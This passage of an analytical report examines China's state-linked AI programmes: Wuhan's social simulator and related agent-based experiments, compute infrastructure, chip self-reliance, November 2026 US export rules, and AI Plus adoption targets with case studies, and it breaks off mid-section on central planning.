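The main project of the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence is a "large-scale social simulator", a computer model of a population in which officials could test decisions. Version 1.0 came out in October 2024. The fullest description is a September 2025 *Science* magazine feature, reprinted in the institute's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). The simulator covers 518 square kilometres of Optics Valley and uses real, anonymised data about its 1.18 million people, which Zhu has said come from individuals, groups and public services.

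Simulated agents represent residents, organisations such as companies and schools, and government bodies. Each agent has motivations and a way of thinking, and can perceive and act. Families and firms should then form as the agents interact. The institute wants to eventually simulate whole civilisations and how they compete, but so far it has simulated nothing larger than a city.

The developers have been open about what officials would get from the simulator. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that it could predict the long-term effects of different social decisions. Zhu mentioned using it for early warnings and to monitor the movement of people through large cities. He plays down any link to the "city brain" systems that Chinese cities already run, though Hannas and colleagues find the connection hard to ignore.

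### A monthly payment, step by step

Suppose officials in Optics Valley want to know whether paying every resident a fixed sum each month would increase spending. The institute's published descriptions of its simulator don't include a worked example, but *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University, tests a basic income in a similar system with agents that run on language models. PKU-Wuhan says its own agents work differently, so the steps below combine its general design with the Tsinghua experiment.

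1. Engineers load data about the population. The Tsinghua team used the demographics of Texas, where a real trial had taken place. Wuhan would use its data on Optics Valley.
2. The software creates the residents. Each receives an age, an education, a personality and an economic position. Wuhan's version would add companies and government bodies as agents.
3. The simulation runs without the payment, while agents work, shop and talk to each other. The economy gradually settles down.
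4. A second run adds the payment. In the Tsinghua experiment, every agent began to receive $1,000 a month at step 96.
5. Researchers compare the two runs. Over the next 24 steps, the agents with the payment spent more and scored lower on a standard questionnaire for depression.
6. They interview the agents about the policy. The Tsinghua agents talked about savings, interest rates and the necessities of life.
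7. Officials receive a forecast and decide whether to try the payment, change the amount and run it again, or drop the idea.

The results were similar to those of the Texas trial, and Piao and colleagues consider this a validation of the simulator. It is weak support, because a language model has probably been trained on text about basic-income trials and may be repeating it. Officials would most want forecasts for policies that nobody has tried, for which the model would have no known results to repeat.

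A test with a hurricane is somewhat better, because the researchers compared the simulation with detailed records of people's movements in Columbia, South Carolina, in 2019. The share of the 1,000 simulated residents who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% when the storm arrived, and then recovered. The general pattern matched the records, with some differences at the height of the storm, but it isn't hard to predict that people will stay at home in a hurricane.

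The most politically revealing experiment simulated online anger over the case of a woman found chained up in Xuzhou, which caused national outrage in 2022. A language model detected "inflammatory" messages on the simulated platform, which then either suspended accounts that kept sending them or cut the connections through which they spread. Suspending accounts worked better. When the agents were interviewed about why they had shared the messages, their answers cited sympathy, a duty to tell others, and a wish to get a response from institutions. A government could use such a tool to learn why people are angry or to find the most efficient way to silence them.

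AgentSociety is less closely connected to the Wuhan simulator than Hannas and colleagues suggest. They treat it as continued development of the simulator, and the messages experiment as a hint of where that project is going. Tsinghua is one of PKU-Wuhan's partners, but the AgentSociety paper lists only Tsinghua addresses, and its agents depend on the kind of model that Zhu's group wants to replace. *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, a Chinese review that takes AgentSociety as its main example, does show interest in using simulators to test policies in advance, rehearse how public opinion might develop, and manage risks and cities.

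### CSET's two studies

Much of what people outside China know about these institutes comes from CSET. Its earlier study covered scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. The researchers searched Chinese and English databases for a dozen topics that might lead to AGI, including memory, reasoning, robotics and brain-like chips. Experts then removed off-topic papers, and the team searched for more work by the people who had written the best remaining papers. The final collection held the full texts of 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors.

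CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. Peking University produced the most papers (153), followed by CASIA (152), Tsinghua (139) and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104). BIGAI, which had only existed since 2020, produced 39. CSET calculates that these five Beijing institutions produced 70% of the total. That figure is probably too high, because it adds up each institution's count, so a paper with authors from both BIGAI and Peking University would be counted twice.

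The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists work on problems related to AGI, but much weaker evidence of an AGI programme. Only 61 of the 850 papers were about AGI in general, and a paper on recognising objects from a few examples could lead to AGI or only to better cameras. The experts excluded thousands of routine papers, so the 850 don't show what share of Chinese AI research relates to AGI. CSET also didn't run the same search for another country. Language models were not a particular focus, so the study provides little evidence about the approach that produced China's best systems.

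The 2025 study of Wuhan by Hannas and colleagues makes bolder claims, describing the city as a test site for AGI that the state plans to extend to the whole country, and the simulator as part of a "design for total management". Its sources are mostly local newspapers, government websites, and the institutes' own pages and speeches, which are good evidence of what the developers hope to do. CSET deserves credit for noticing a project that few people outside China had written about.

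But announcements can't show that the simulator makes accurate forecasts or that officials use it, and some of the study's inferences go further than its sources. Its main evidence that the two groups' work has merged is an October 2024 forum whose title mentioned both industry and social governance. The study also treats a National Natural Science Foundation funding guide as confirmation of state support for the simulator, but the passage it quotes is a request for realistic simulations with many agents and mentions neither Wuhan nor PKU-Wuhan. Wuhan AI Research promises to serve "the whole country", but this is weak evidence of a national rollout because that institute belongs to CASIA's side of the work and many Chinese organisations have similar slogans.

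### What they have delivered

BIGAI has the stronger record of the two groups in published research. Besides TongSIM, it unveiled OmniXtreme in March 2026, which lets humanoid robots do backflips, martial-arts kicks and dozens of other difficult movements with one algorithm, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). These movements are impressive robotics, but they don't test whether an agent can choose its own tasks or understand what people want.

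BIGAI's main demonstration of those abilities is Tong Tong, a virtual child it introduced in 2024. In the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024), Zhu claimed Tong Tong grasps people's intentions and offers help when they are busy. By 2025 BIGAI had raised the age it assigns Tong Tong from three to six and said it could negotiate for what it wanted.

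BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* scores models on chores in a simulated home. In late November 2026, the top five models in its public ranking were all American models from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of only 24.5. It scored 68 at choosing gifts but about 3 at working out what buttons do. These results support BIGAI's view that general models of that generation struggled with ordinary physical tasks. They don't show that BIGAI's own approach works better, because the ranking has no score for Tong Tong.

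CASIA's model has some plausible uses. *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, on the website of Huawei's AI software MindSpore, describes its use in a neurosurgery robot that combines sight and touch, in helping to diagnose rare diseases, and in reading images of traffic violations. Version 3.0 followed in November 2024, and by 2026 the team had moved on to training robots and assisting scientists. CASIA's partner institute in Wuhan is also working on floods and water supply. Wuhan University's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025) announced a joint project to model rivers, weather and water use. A watershed is a more promising subject for simulation than a society, because water obeys known physical laws and researchers can check forecasts against gauge readings.

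The social simulator has the fewest demonstrated results. The *Science* feature gives no accuracy figures for it and mentions no decision that it changed. PKU-Wuhan plans to open it to researchers around the world, which would let others test it. Its most visible product so far is a virtual-reality attraction about the history of civilisation, which China Daily's *OVC's intelligent society VR experience hall opens* (2024) links to a national test base for social governance. The attraction won a UNESCO education award.

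Private laboratories have delivered much more that outsiders can check. For example, anyone can download and test Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is 28 times the size of Zidong Taichu 3.0, a model that reportedly has 100 billion parameters. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two. The closest available evidence is a Hong Kong ranking of how well models reason about images in Chinese, in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* by Jiang, Lu and colleagues. ByteDance's Doubao scored highest among the Chinese models, with 85%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 81%. Every Chinese model in the top thirteen came from a company, though Zidong Taichu may not have been included in the ranking.

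Rankings like this are not entirely fair to BIGAI, which never set out to build the best chatbot. If intelligence needs a body and values of its own, BIGAI's work could matter more in ten years than it does now. For now, though, a Chinese ministry that wanted the country's most capable general model would have to get it from a company.

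## Would infrastructure and self-reliance come first?

Infrastructure and self-reliance are the best documented of the projected priorities because the Chinese state is already pursuing both. Officials plan computing power together with electricity, and they want more of that computing to run on Chinese chips. They are building infrastructure for AI, and there is much less evidence for the common projection that AGI would build and run the infrastructure itself. A government that never expected AGI could also have good reasons for everything described below.

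### East Data, West Computing

China's richest provinces, in the east, use the most data but are short of energy. In 2022 the government launched East Data, West Computing (东数西算), a project to put more data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Yu lists computing hubs in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

Inner Mongolia has been especially popular with computing companies. Wind and solar power there costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, the air is cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months a year, and signals reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had operations in the region and had invested more than 200 billion yuan.

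To match computing with electricity, according to Yu, planners are siting data centres alongside huge wind and solar bases in the north-west, nuclear plants on the coast and upgraded coal plants in the central provinces, and ultra-high-voltage lines carry electricity between regions. China has about twice the energy capacity of the United States, and that capacity is still growing fast. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes that China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025. He is disappointed that the plan does little to replace coal.

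Cheap electricity saves little money compared with the cost of chips. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year would pay about 3 billion yuan ($450 million) for power at Inner Mongolia's price, while filling it with advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. The bigger advantage is that power is available, so a company can switch on its machines without waiting years for a grid connection. Plentiful power also makes it easier to use Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

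### The national computing network

The government now wants to connect these data centres so that a customer in one province can use spare machines in another. Data centres list their capacity on a national platform, which is gradually linking up with platforms in 31 provinces and regions. A scheduling system sends each job to a centre with room for it. Xinhua reports more than 10,000 business users, over 200 suppliers and more than 70 "corridors" that connect computing hubs to the regions that need them. The official "8+10+3" layout consists of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity.

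In June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity, up from roughly 790 a year earlier. If the government counts in the usual way, that equals around 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, at about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop) each.

Officials have announced two large sums for this network, and people often confuse them:

- **2 trillion yuan over five years.** Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Beijing was drafting a plan of this size, with state telecoms operators running the data centres and at least 80% Chinese technology inside them, as The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) relates. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had projected the same total in January 2025.
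- **4 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030.** A spokesperson for the planning agency NDRC gave this figure for new direct investment in computing networks, and said that most of it would come from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

Neither sum can simply be added to companies' stated spending plans. The 4 trillion yuan is largely a forecast of company spending, so adding those plans to it would count much of the same money twice.

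### Chinese and American spending in 2026

The leading American companies are spending about five times as much on AI infrastructure as the Chinese ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) estimates that AI spending by big Chinese internet, telecoms and data-centre companies will double this year, based on the companies' plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending figures that four American companies gave investors in October: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta.

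| What the figure counts | 2026 spending |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, large Chinese companies (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion (932 billion yuan) |
| All capital spending, four American companies (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion |
| Data centres in the United States (Rhodium Group) | about $800 billion |

The $139 billion is 19% of the midpoint of Fitzgerald's range and 17% of Rhodium's own American figure. Both American totals are imperfect. Fitzgerald's includes things like Amazon's warehouses, which makes the gap look too big, but leaves out companies such as Oracle, which makes it look too small.

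ByteDance may account for half of the Chinese total. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) relays reports that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026 and perhaps $100 billion in 2027. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). The four companies Fitzgerald covers spent over $210 billion in the same quarter.

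The state's plans don't close the gap with American spending. Trivium calculates that the planned 2 trillion yuan over five years is about $60 billion a year, which it calls "peanuts" beside the American total. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are also running short of cash. Together they had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026.

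### Why spending is a poor measure of computing power

The gap in computing capacity between the two countries may be smaller than the fivefold gap in spending. In a note reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, Goldman Sachs estimated that in mid-2025 China had 60% of the data-centre capacity of the United States. The bank attributed the difference to much lower building costs in China and to the government leading a large part of the spending, which therefore does not appear in company accounts. But the estimate covers data centres in general, and many of them hold ordinary servers that are no use for training a large model.

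Spending can also rise faster than computing power. Alibaba's capital spending grew 60% in a year, which the company attributed partly to higher prices for chip components (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). But a laboratory that trains its model on rented chips in Malaysia gains computing power without any capital spending in China.

Chip counts are also misleading, because chips vary so much in performance. Alibaba's new V900 chip has three times the performance of the M890 it replaces, so a thousand V900s are equivalent to three thousand M890s. Even the best chips contribute nothing to a training run if they are in the wrong place. The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, would take with chips like the H100, assuming that they reach 40% of their theoretical speed.

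| Chips working on one model | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | nearly 8 years |
| 10,000 | over 9 months |
| 100,000 | about 1 month |
| 2.2 million (China's total capacity) | about 32 hours |

China has far more computing power than one such run needs, but a laboratory's problem is getting tens of thousands of good chips in one place for months at a time. The smallest cluster in the table is the size the industry ministry asked for in its 2023 funding round for 通用人工智能.

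### Idle centres and scattered chips

Local officials put much of China's computing power in the wrong place. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets for going digital. They often paid little attention to whether the grid could power the centres, the buildings suited AI, or anyone wanted to use them. Meanwhile, state companies and government offices preferred to keep servers on their own premises. Only about 28% of Chinese computing use goes through the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, so many small centres compete for the same limited supply of AI chips.

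ChinaTalk's sceptic, who also complained that chips were scattered, cited an estimate that China added 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. That estimate is old, and the boom of 2026 may have filled some of the empty centres. There seems to be no recent public figure for idle capacity. The government may have one, because the industry ministry announced in September that it can monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

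The new five-year plan addresses the problem in three ways. The national network should send work to underused centres, Beijing will take back some control over where local governments build, and organisations should move to large public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Schaefer thinks the state chose to focus on efficiency because it can do little more to speed up the development of better chips, but it can directly stop a city from building a useless data centre.

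This is a sensible way to get more from scarce hardware, but it may not work quickly. The officials who wasted the money were responding to targets from above, and a new target for "orderly construction" could lead to new forms of superficial compliance.

### Could the pooled network train a frontier model?

A connection of 100 gigabits per second between data centres would probably not be enough on its own to train one model across them, at least not in the way that companies train their largest models today. Each group of chips works on a different part of the data and calculates small corrections to the model, and the groups have to combine their corrections before they can take the next step. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up about 4 terabytes. The connection would need more than five minutes to carry that much data, and a training run involves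 many thousands of steps. Inside a single data centre, thousands of short, fast cables carry the data at the same time.

Engineers can reduce this problem by compressing the corrections or combining them less often. Google has trained large models across several data centres, but these were its own sites, with the same chips and very fast links between them. China's network joins centres with different owners and different chips, and software for one kind of chip often won't run on another.

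Running a finished model is much easier to spread across different sites. One machine or a small group can answer a user's question without connecting to machines elsewhere in the country, so a scheduler can send the question wherever there is spare capacity. Some newer training methods also suit a scattered network, because the model learns by attempting huge numbers of tasks and the attempts can run in different places. The network could therefore do part of the work on a frontier model, even if the central part needed one big cluster.

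Official descriptions mostly fit this division. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) gives four examples of uses for computing power: estimating the calories in a photographed meal, managing traffic, scheduling factory work and making visual effects. All four involve running models. But a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center mentioned training large models, along with film rendering, self-driving cars and finance.

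Another clause in the five-year plan matters more for AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in DigiChina's forum that the planners want to "explore" building "ultra-large" computing clusters, the same word the plan uses for AGI. China Mobile is also developing sites that would draw a gigawatt or more. One site of that size, full of good chips, would be more useful for training than hundreds of small centres.

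### Chinese chips

Self-reliance depends most on chips. Huawei offers the most complete Chinese alternative to Nvidia, because its Ascend chips come with CANN, a software layer that does the job of Nvidia's CUDA. The state guarantees customers for Huawei and its Chinese rivals and gives them tax breaks. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that in May 2026 ByteDance was spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly to follow Beijing's wishes and partly to reduce its political risks.

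In September, Alibaba unveiled the V900, which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the most powerful AI chip in China. It should go on sale in early 2027. Alibaba also announced a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters and a target of more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2032. ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) adds that training frontier models in China still often relies on Nvidia. One analyst quoted there says progress will depend on China's chip factories as well as its designers.

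Rhodium reports that chip supplies from SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, rose in 2026. Tencent's spending fell in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, which is another reason not to treat low spending as a sign of low ambition.

Chinese chips are therefore good enough to run many models and reduce the damage from American export controls. But they are not yet the first choice for training the best models, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips showed.

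### The American rules of November 2026

US rules stopped companies from shipping the best chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese laboratories could get around the shortage by renting the same chips over the internet in other countries, usually in Southeast Asia. A new US rule closed most of this gap on 19 November. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade the existing restrictions.

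Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them.
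- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for many American companies.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

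A limit of 760 chips is very strict. At the speeds in the table above, a cluster that size would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Chinese companies reacted within days. Wu told investors on 19 November that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing power and its total investment, two months after announcing the 20-gigawatt goal. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese suppliers, and that Tencent may move as much as half. Z.ai's next main model is behind schedule. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

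It is too early to know how large the effect will be. The rule is only two weeks old, existing customers still have until February, some data centres may get licences, and a model can be late for many other reasons. But if Moonshot's estimate is right, the gap between Chinese and American models could grow considerably in 2027.

Money is a separate limit. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". He said this even though the company had raised more than $7 billion in June and was already seeking more.

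The rules may help Beijing by moving American companies' potential customers to Chinese chipmakers, a change Beijing had been pushing for with only partial success. But they also slow progress on models, and how much that matters depends on what the government wants from AI.

### Preparing for AGI, or ordinary industrial policy?

The build-out looks more like ordinary industrial policy than part of a race. The leadership made the computing network one of "six networks" in April 2026, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes, and Xinhua says the investment is meant to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. The NDRC expects 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes over five years, more than it expects for computing, so the scale of the computing investment is not in itself evidence of a race.

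Rhodium expects any larger state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to frontier laboratories. A government that believed AGI was close would have an obvious reason to spend some of its money on what Liang has publicly said DeepSeek can't afford.

The case for AGI preparation is that power lines, sites, cooling and chip factories take years to build, so a state that already has them can start a large AI programme much faster than one that doesn't. The planners put ultra-large clusters and AGI in the same document. They might reasonably build general infrastructure now and decide later how to use it. But almost any large investment in computing would leave that choice open, so even rapid growth in total capacity doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

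More specific facts could help distinguish a race to AGI from ordinary industrial policy. The most useful would be who gets to use the first ultra-large clusters. If one laboratory received 100,000 of the best available chips for six months while paying customers waited, ordinary industrial policy would be a poor explanation. Renting the same cluster to carmakers, banks and hospitals would be hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. Published data on the share of the network's capacity used for training would also help, but would need careful interpretation because companies also train many small models for everyday uses.

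Beijing's response to the November rules will be another test of its priorities, because it may have to choose between faster AI progress in 2027 and a larger market for Huawei's and Alibaba's chips. So far it has mostly chosen self-reliance, but it has made exceptions when companies badly needed them.

If a state AGI programme did appear, chips would probably be its main need, and improving them would probably be one of its first uses. Schaefer is right that the state can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips, but a machine that could do an engineer's work might speed it up. Better chips would reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers and give the AGI more computing power. This is only an inference from the chip shortage, since the five-year plan's clause on AGI does not specify any use for the technology.

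## Would it be used to optimise the economy and government?

China would probably use AGI to optimise its economy and government, but its policies and working systems so far aim at many separate improvements in factories, cities and offices. There is little sign of a central AI meant to plan the economy. AI Plus, the official programme for spreading AI, has numerical targets for 2027 and 2030, but nobody has defined them clearly enough to tell whether China has met them. Most of the gains are reported by the companies and governments that run the systems. A much stronger AI would help planners calculate, but false information and bad incentives have harmed planned economies at least as much as slow calculation has.

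### What AI Plus covers

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets out work in six areas:

- **Science and technology:** faster discovery, large scientific models, and AI tools for fields such as biomanufacturing and quantum technology.
- **Industry:** AI in design, testing, production and supply chains, along with smart farm machinery and automated services in finance, law and logistics.
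- **Consumption:** AI phones and computers, connected cars, home robots and companionship apps.
- **Livelihoods:** teaching, medical diagnosis, care for old people and children, and measures to limit job losses.
- **Governance:** city management, official paperwork, public tenders, disaster prevention, public security and pollution monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source models, help for developing countries and a larger role for the United Nations.

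China aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 it aims to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society, a goal with no numerical measure. Regions adapt the work to local conditions.

Some of this resembles economic planning. The State Council wants AI to coordinate supply chains and match supply with demand, and to be used in "command and decision-making" for public safety. But it does not propose having AI set prices or tell companies how much to produce.

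AI Plus has become more politically important since 2025. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council recently issued joint guidelines on productivity that stress implementing AI Plus in full, according to Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026).

Manufacturing has its own plan, which the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies published in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for the following by 2027:

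- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing;
- 1,000 industrial AI agents;
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets;
- 500 typical uses that other factories can copy;
- 1,000 benchmark companies;
- two or three globally influential companies that dominate their "ecosystems".

The ministry calls its approach "market-led" and encourages local governments to hand out vouchers for computing power and models. Most of the six targets are easy to count, and they are easy to meet because the officials who need 1,000 benchmark companies also select those companies. None of the targets requires factories to become cheaper, faster or more accurate.

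### Can the 70% target be missed?

The 70% target has no stated denominator, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, noted that the government had given no guidance on measurement. Geopolitechs took the target to mean 70% of people in China, while American Affairs took it to mean 70% integration of AI into the six areas. The Chinese text also adds the word 等 ("and others") after devices and agents, which lets officials include other applications.

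Chinese officials can set targets specific enough to show whether they have been met. *5G 应用发展主要指标*, a list of targets for 5G mobile networks, sets a 40% target for individual use, measured as the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. For industry, the target is for 35% of large industrial companies to use 5G in production or operations.

Without a definition like these, officials can choose among very different figures for AI. The NDRC's figure below comes from a July press conference covered in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026), and the industry ministry's comes from 第一财经's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). The survey of agents is from Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). The two figures from a state research centre for industrial information security were reported in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026).

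| What the figure counts | Who measured it | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Penetration" of AI in key industries | NDRC | over 80% |
| Companies that use AI agents | Shaqiu, a Chinese think tank | 40.3% |
| Use of AI in key manufacturing tasks | State research centre | 34.2% |
| Larger manufacturers that use AI | Industry ministry | over 30% |
| Larger manufacturers that use large models | State research centre | 10.6% |

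These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. An industry may count as "penetrated" when only some of its companies use AI, and a factory with an old camera system for spotting scratches uses AI but not a large model. By the NDRC's measure, China passed the 70% mark more than a year early. The rate for key manufacturing tasks rose by 5.5 percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would reach 70% around the start of 2033.

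The NDRC expects AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. People replace their phones every few years, so the share of AI devices will rise even if many owners never use the AI features.

The target can still influence behaviour. A mayor who doesn't know how Beijing will measure AI use has a reason to support as many visible projects as possible. According to 第一财经, the NDRC said in November that it would write guidelines for classifying uses of AI, which might eventually make the figures easier to compare.

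### Traffic lights in Hangzhou

City Brain, which Alibaba and the Hangzhou government began designing in 2016, is the best-known Chinese system for optimising a public service. It uses video from junction cameras and the GPS positions of cars and buses to estimate where traffic is building up, then changes the timing of the lights. By early 2019 it coordinated more than 1,000 road signals, according to CNN (2019).

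Supporters make three main claims for City Brain. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that average speeds rose 15.3% on roads where it controlled the lights at 128 junctions. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* largely credits the system for Hangzhou's fall from fifth place among China's most congested cities in 2016 to 57th in 2018. Alibaba told CNN that fire engines and ambulances now reached emergencies in half the time.

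All three claims compare Hangzhou before and after City Brain, so they can't separate its effect from that of everything else that changed. A city can also fall in a congestion ranking because traffic elsewhere has got worse. The outside evidence in CNN's report is one driver's account that the roads were much better.

Hangzhou was also extending its metro in the same years. In *Subways and Road Congestion*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues studied 45 subway openings in China using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in speed on affected roads with the change on other roads over the same period. Rush-hour speeds on nearby roads rose by about 4% in the first year after a line opened. A new line could therefore explain part of a 15.3% rise, but probably not all of it. The same method would suit City Brain, since engineers could compare junctions under its control with similar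 junctions that still used fixed timings.

By 2020 City Brain covered 11 areas, including health care and city administration, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020). Its camera network is also useful to the police.

Traffic is unusually easy to optimise because nearly everyone wants shorter journeys, cameras show within minutes whether a change has worked, and a car's location is hard to falsify. Few decisions about a national economy have all these advantages.

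### A warehouse in Nanjing

The telecoms company ZTE runs more than 80 AI agents at its factory in Nanjing, where the warehouse has over 100,000 storage locations. According to Xinhua, several agents decide which box should go to which point on the production line, and when. At night another agent looks at the next day's orders, works out which materials the factory will need most, and has machines move them closer to the line.

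ZTE's vice president, Zhou Jianfeng, said that the distance travelled to collect materials had fallen by about 60%, from more than 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. The company measured this itself by comparing the warehouse before and after. It did not say whether the factory handled the same volume of goods in both periods, and Xinhua mentions no outside check.

The saving is also small in absolute terms, at 240 kilometres a month, or about 8 kilometres a day for the whole warehouse. The agents in the factory's supply chain process over 9 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day. The main benefit may be that materials arrive on time and the line rarely stops, but ZTE would need to publish figures for delays and total costs to show that.

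Its difficulty in proving a return would not be unusual. In a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 88% of organisations were building AI agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on investment across several uses. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, told Xinhua that agents are still too unreliable for long tasks, which keeps companies from using them in core operations.

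### Language models in government offices

Local governments adopted language models quickly after DeepSeek became famous. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models. The district said they corrected the format of official documents with over 95% accuracy and cut checking time by 90% compared with staff doing the same work. These results are plausible for a routine task, but they don't measure whether residents received better decisions.

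Later accounts include even fewer measurements. People's Daily Online's *Uncovering the 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026) mentions agents that answer residents' requests around the clock, but gives no figures. 邹 (2026) describes a customs officer in Hangzhou who looked at a medicine in the post through AI glasses. The glasses sent an image to a database, identified the medicine as a suspected controlled drug and warned the officer. One success can't show how many drugs the glasses miss or how often they raise false alarms. Customs could find out by having officers check the same parcels with and without the glasses.

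Officials seem more cautious about using AI in government than in industry. The State Council wants AI to enter government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because their problems are clear and their gains are measurable. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that Zhu warns against adopting AI in education, health care and public administration just because others are doing so.

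### Could AI make central planning work?

City Brain and ZTE's agents each optimise one operation. A planned economy would have to do this for millions of products at once, and economists have argued for a century about whether that is possible.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned every factory would not know the real cost of anything. Suppose the state could make a power cable from copper or aluminium. Engineers can work out how many kilograms of each metal the cable needs, but to choose sensibly, planners must also know how valuable each metal would be in its other uses, from motors to window frames. Market prices summarise this information because buyers compete for the metal. If nobody buys or sells the metal, it has no real price.

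Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, added that much of the knowledge a planner needs is local and short-lived. A foreman knows which machine is about to break, and a haulier knows that a half-empty lorry is leaving tomorrow. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users save copper without knowing what caused the shortage. A central office would have to learn all their circumstances before it could give equally good instructions.

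Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that the market is a slow calculating device, and that an electronic computer could solve the same equations in less than a second. AI strengthens this reply because planners could now read payments, orders and sensor data as they arrive, and an AGI might estimate what people want from their behaviour. Large companies already plan the movement of millions of goods without running a market between their warehouses.

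But those companies buy and sell at outside prices, which they can use to judge whether their plans are any good. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until someone tries something, so no sensor can collect it. And companies would have powerful AI too, so they would change their plans faster and in more complicated ways, giving the planner more to predict.

### A perfect calculation with false reports

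Faster computers do not solve the separate problem of false reporting. A planner might want 100 machines made with as little steel as possible, from two factories that can each make up to 80.

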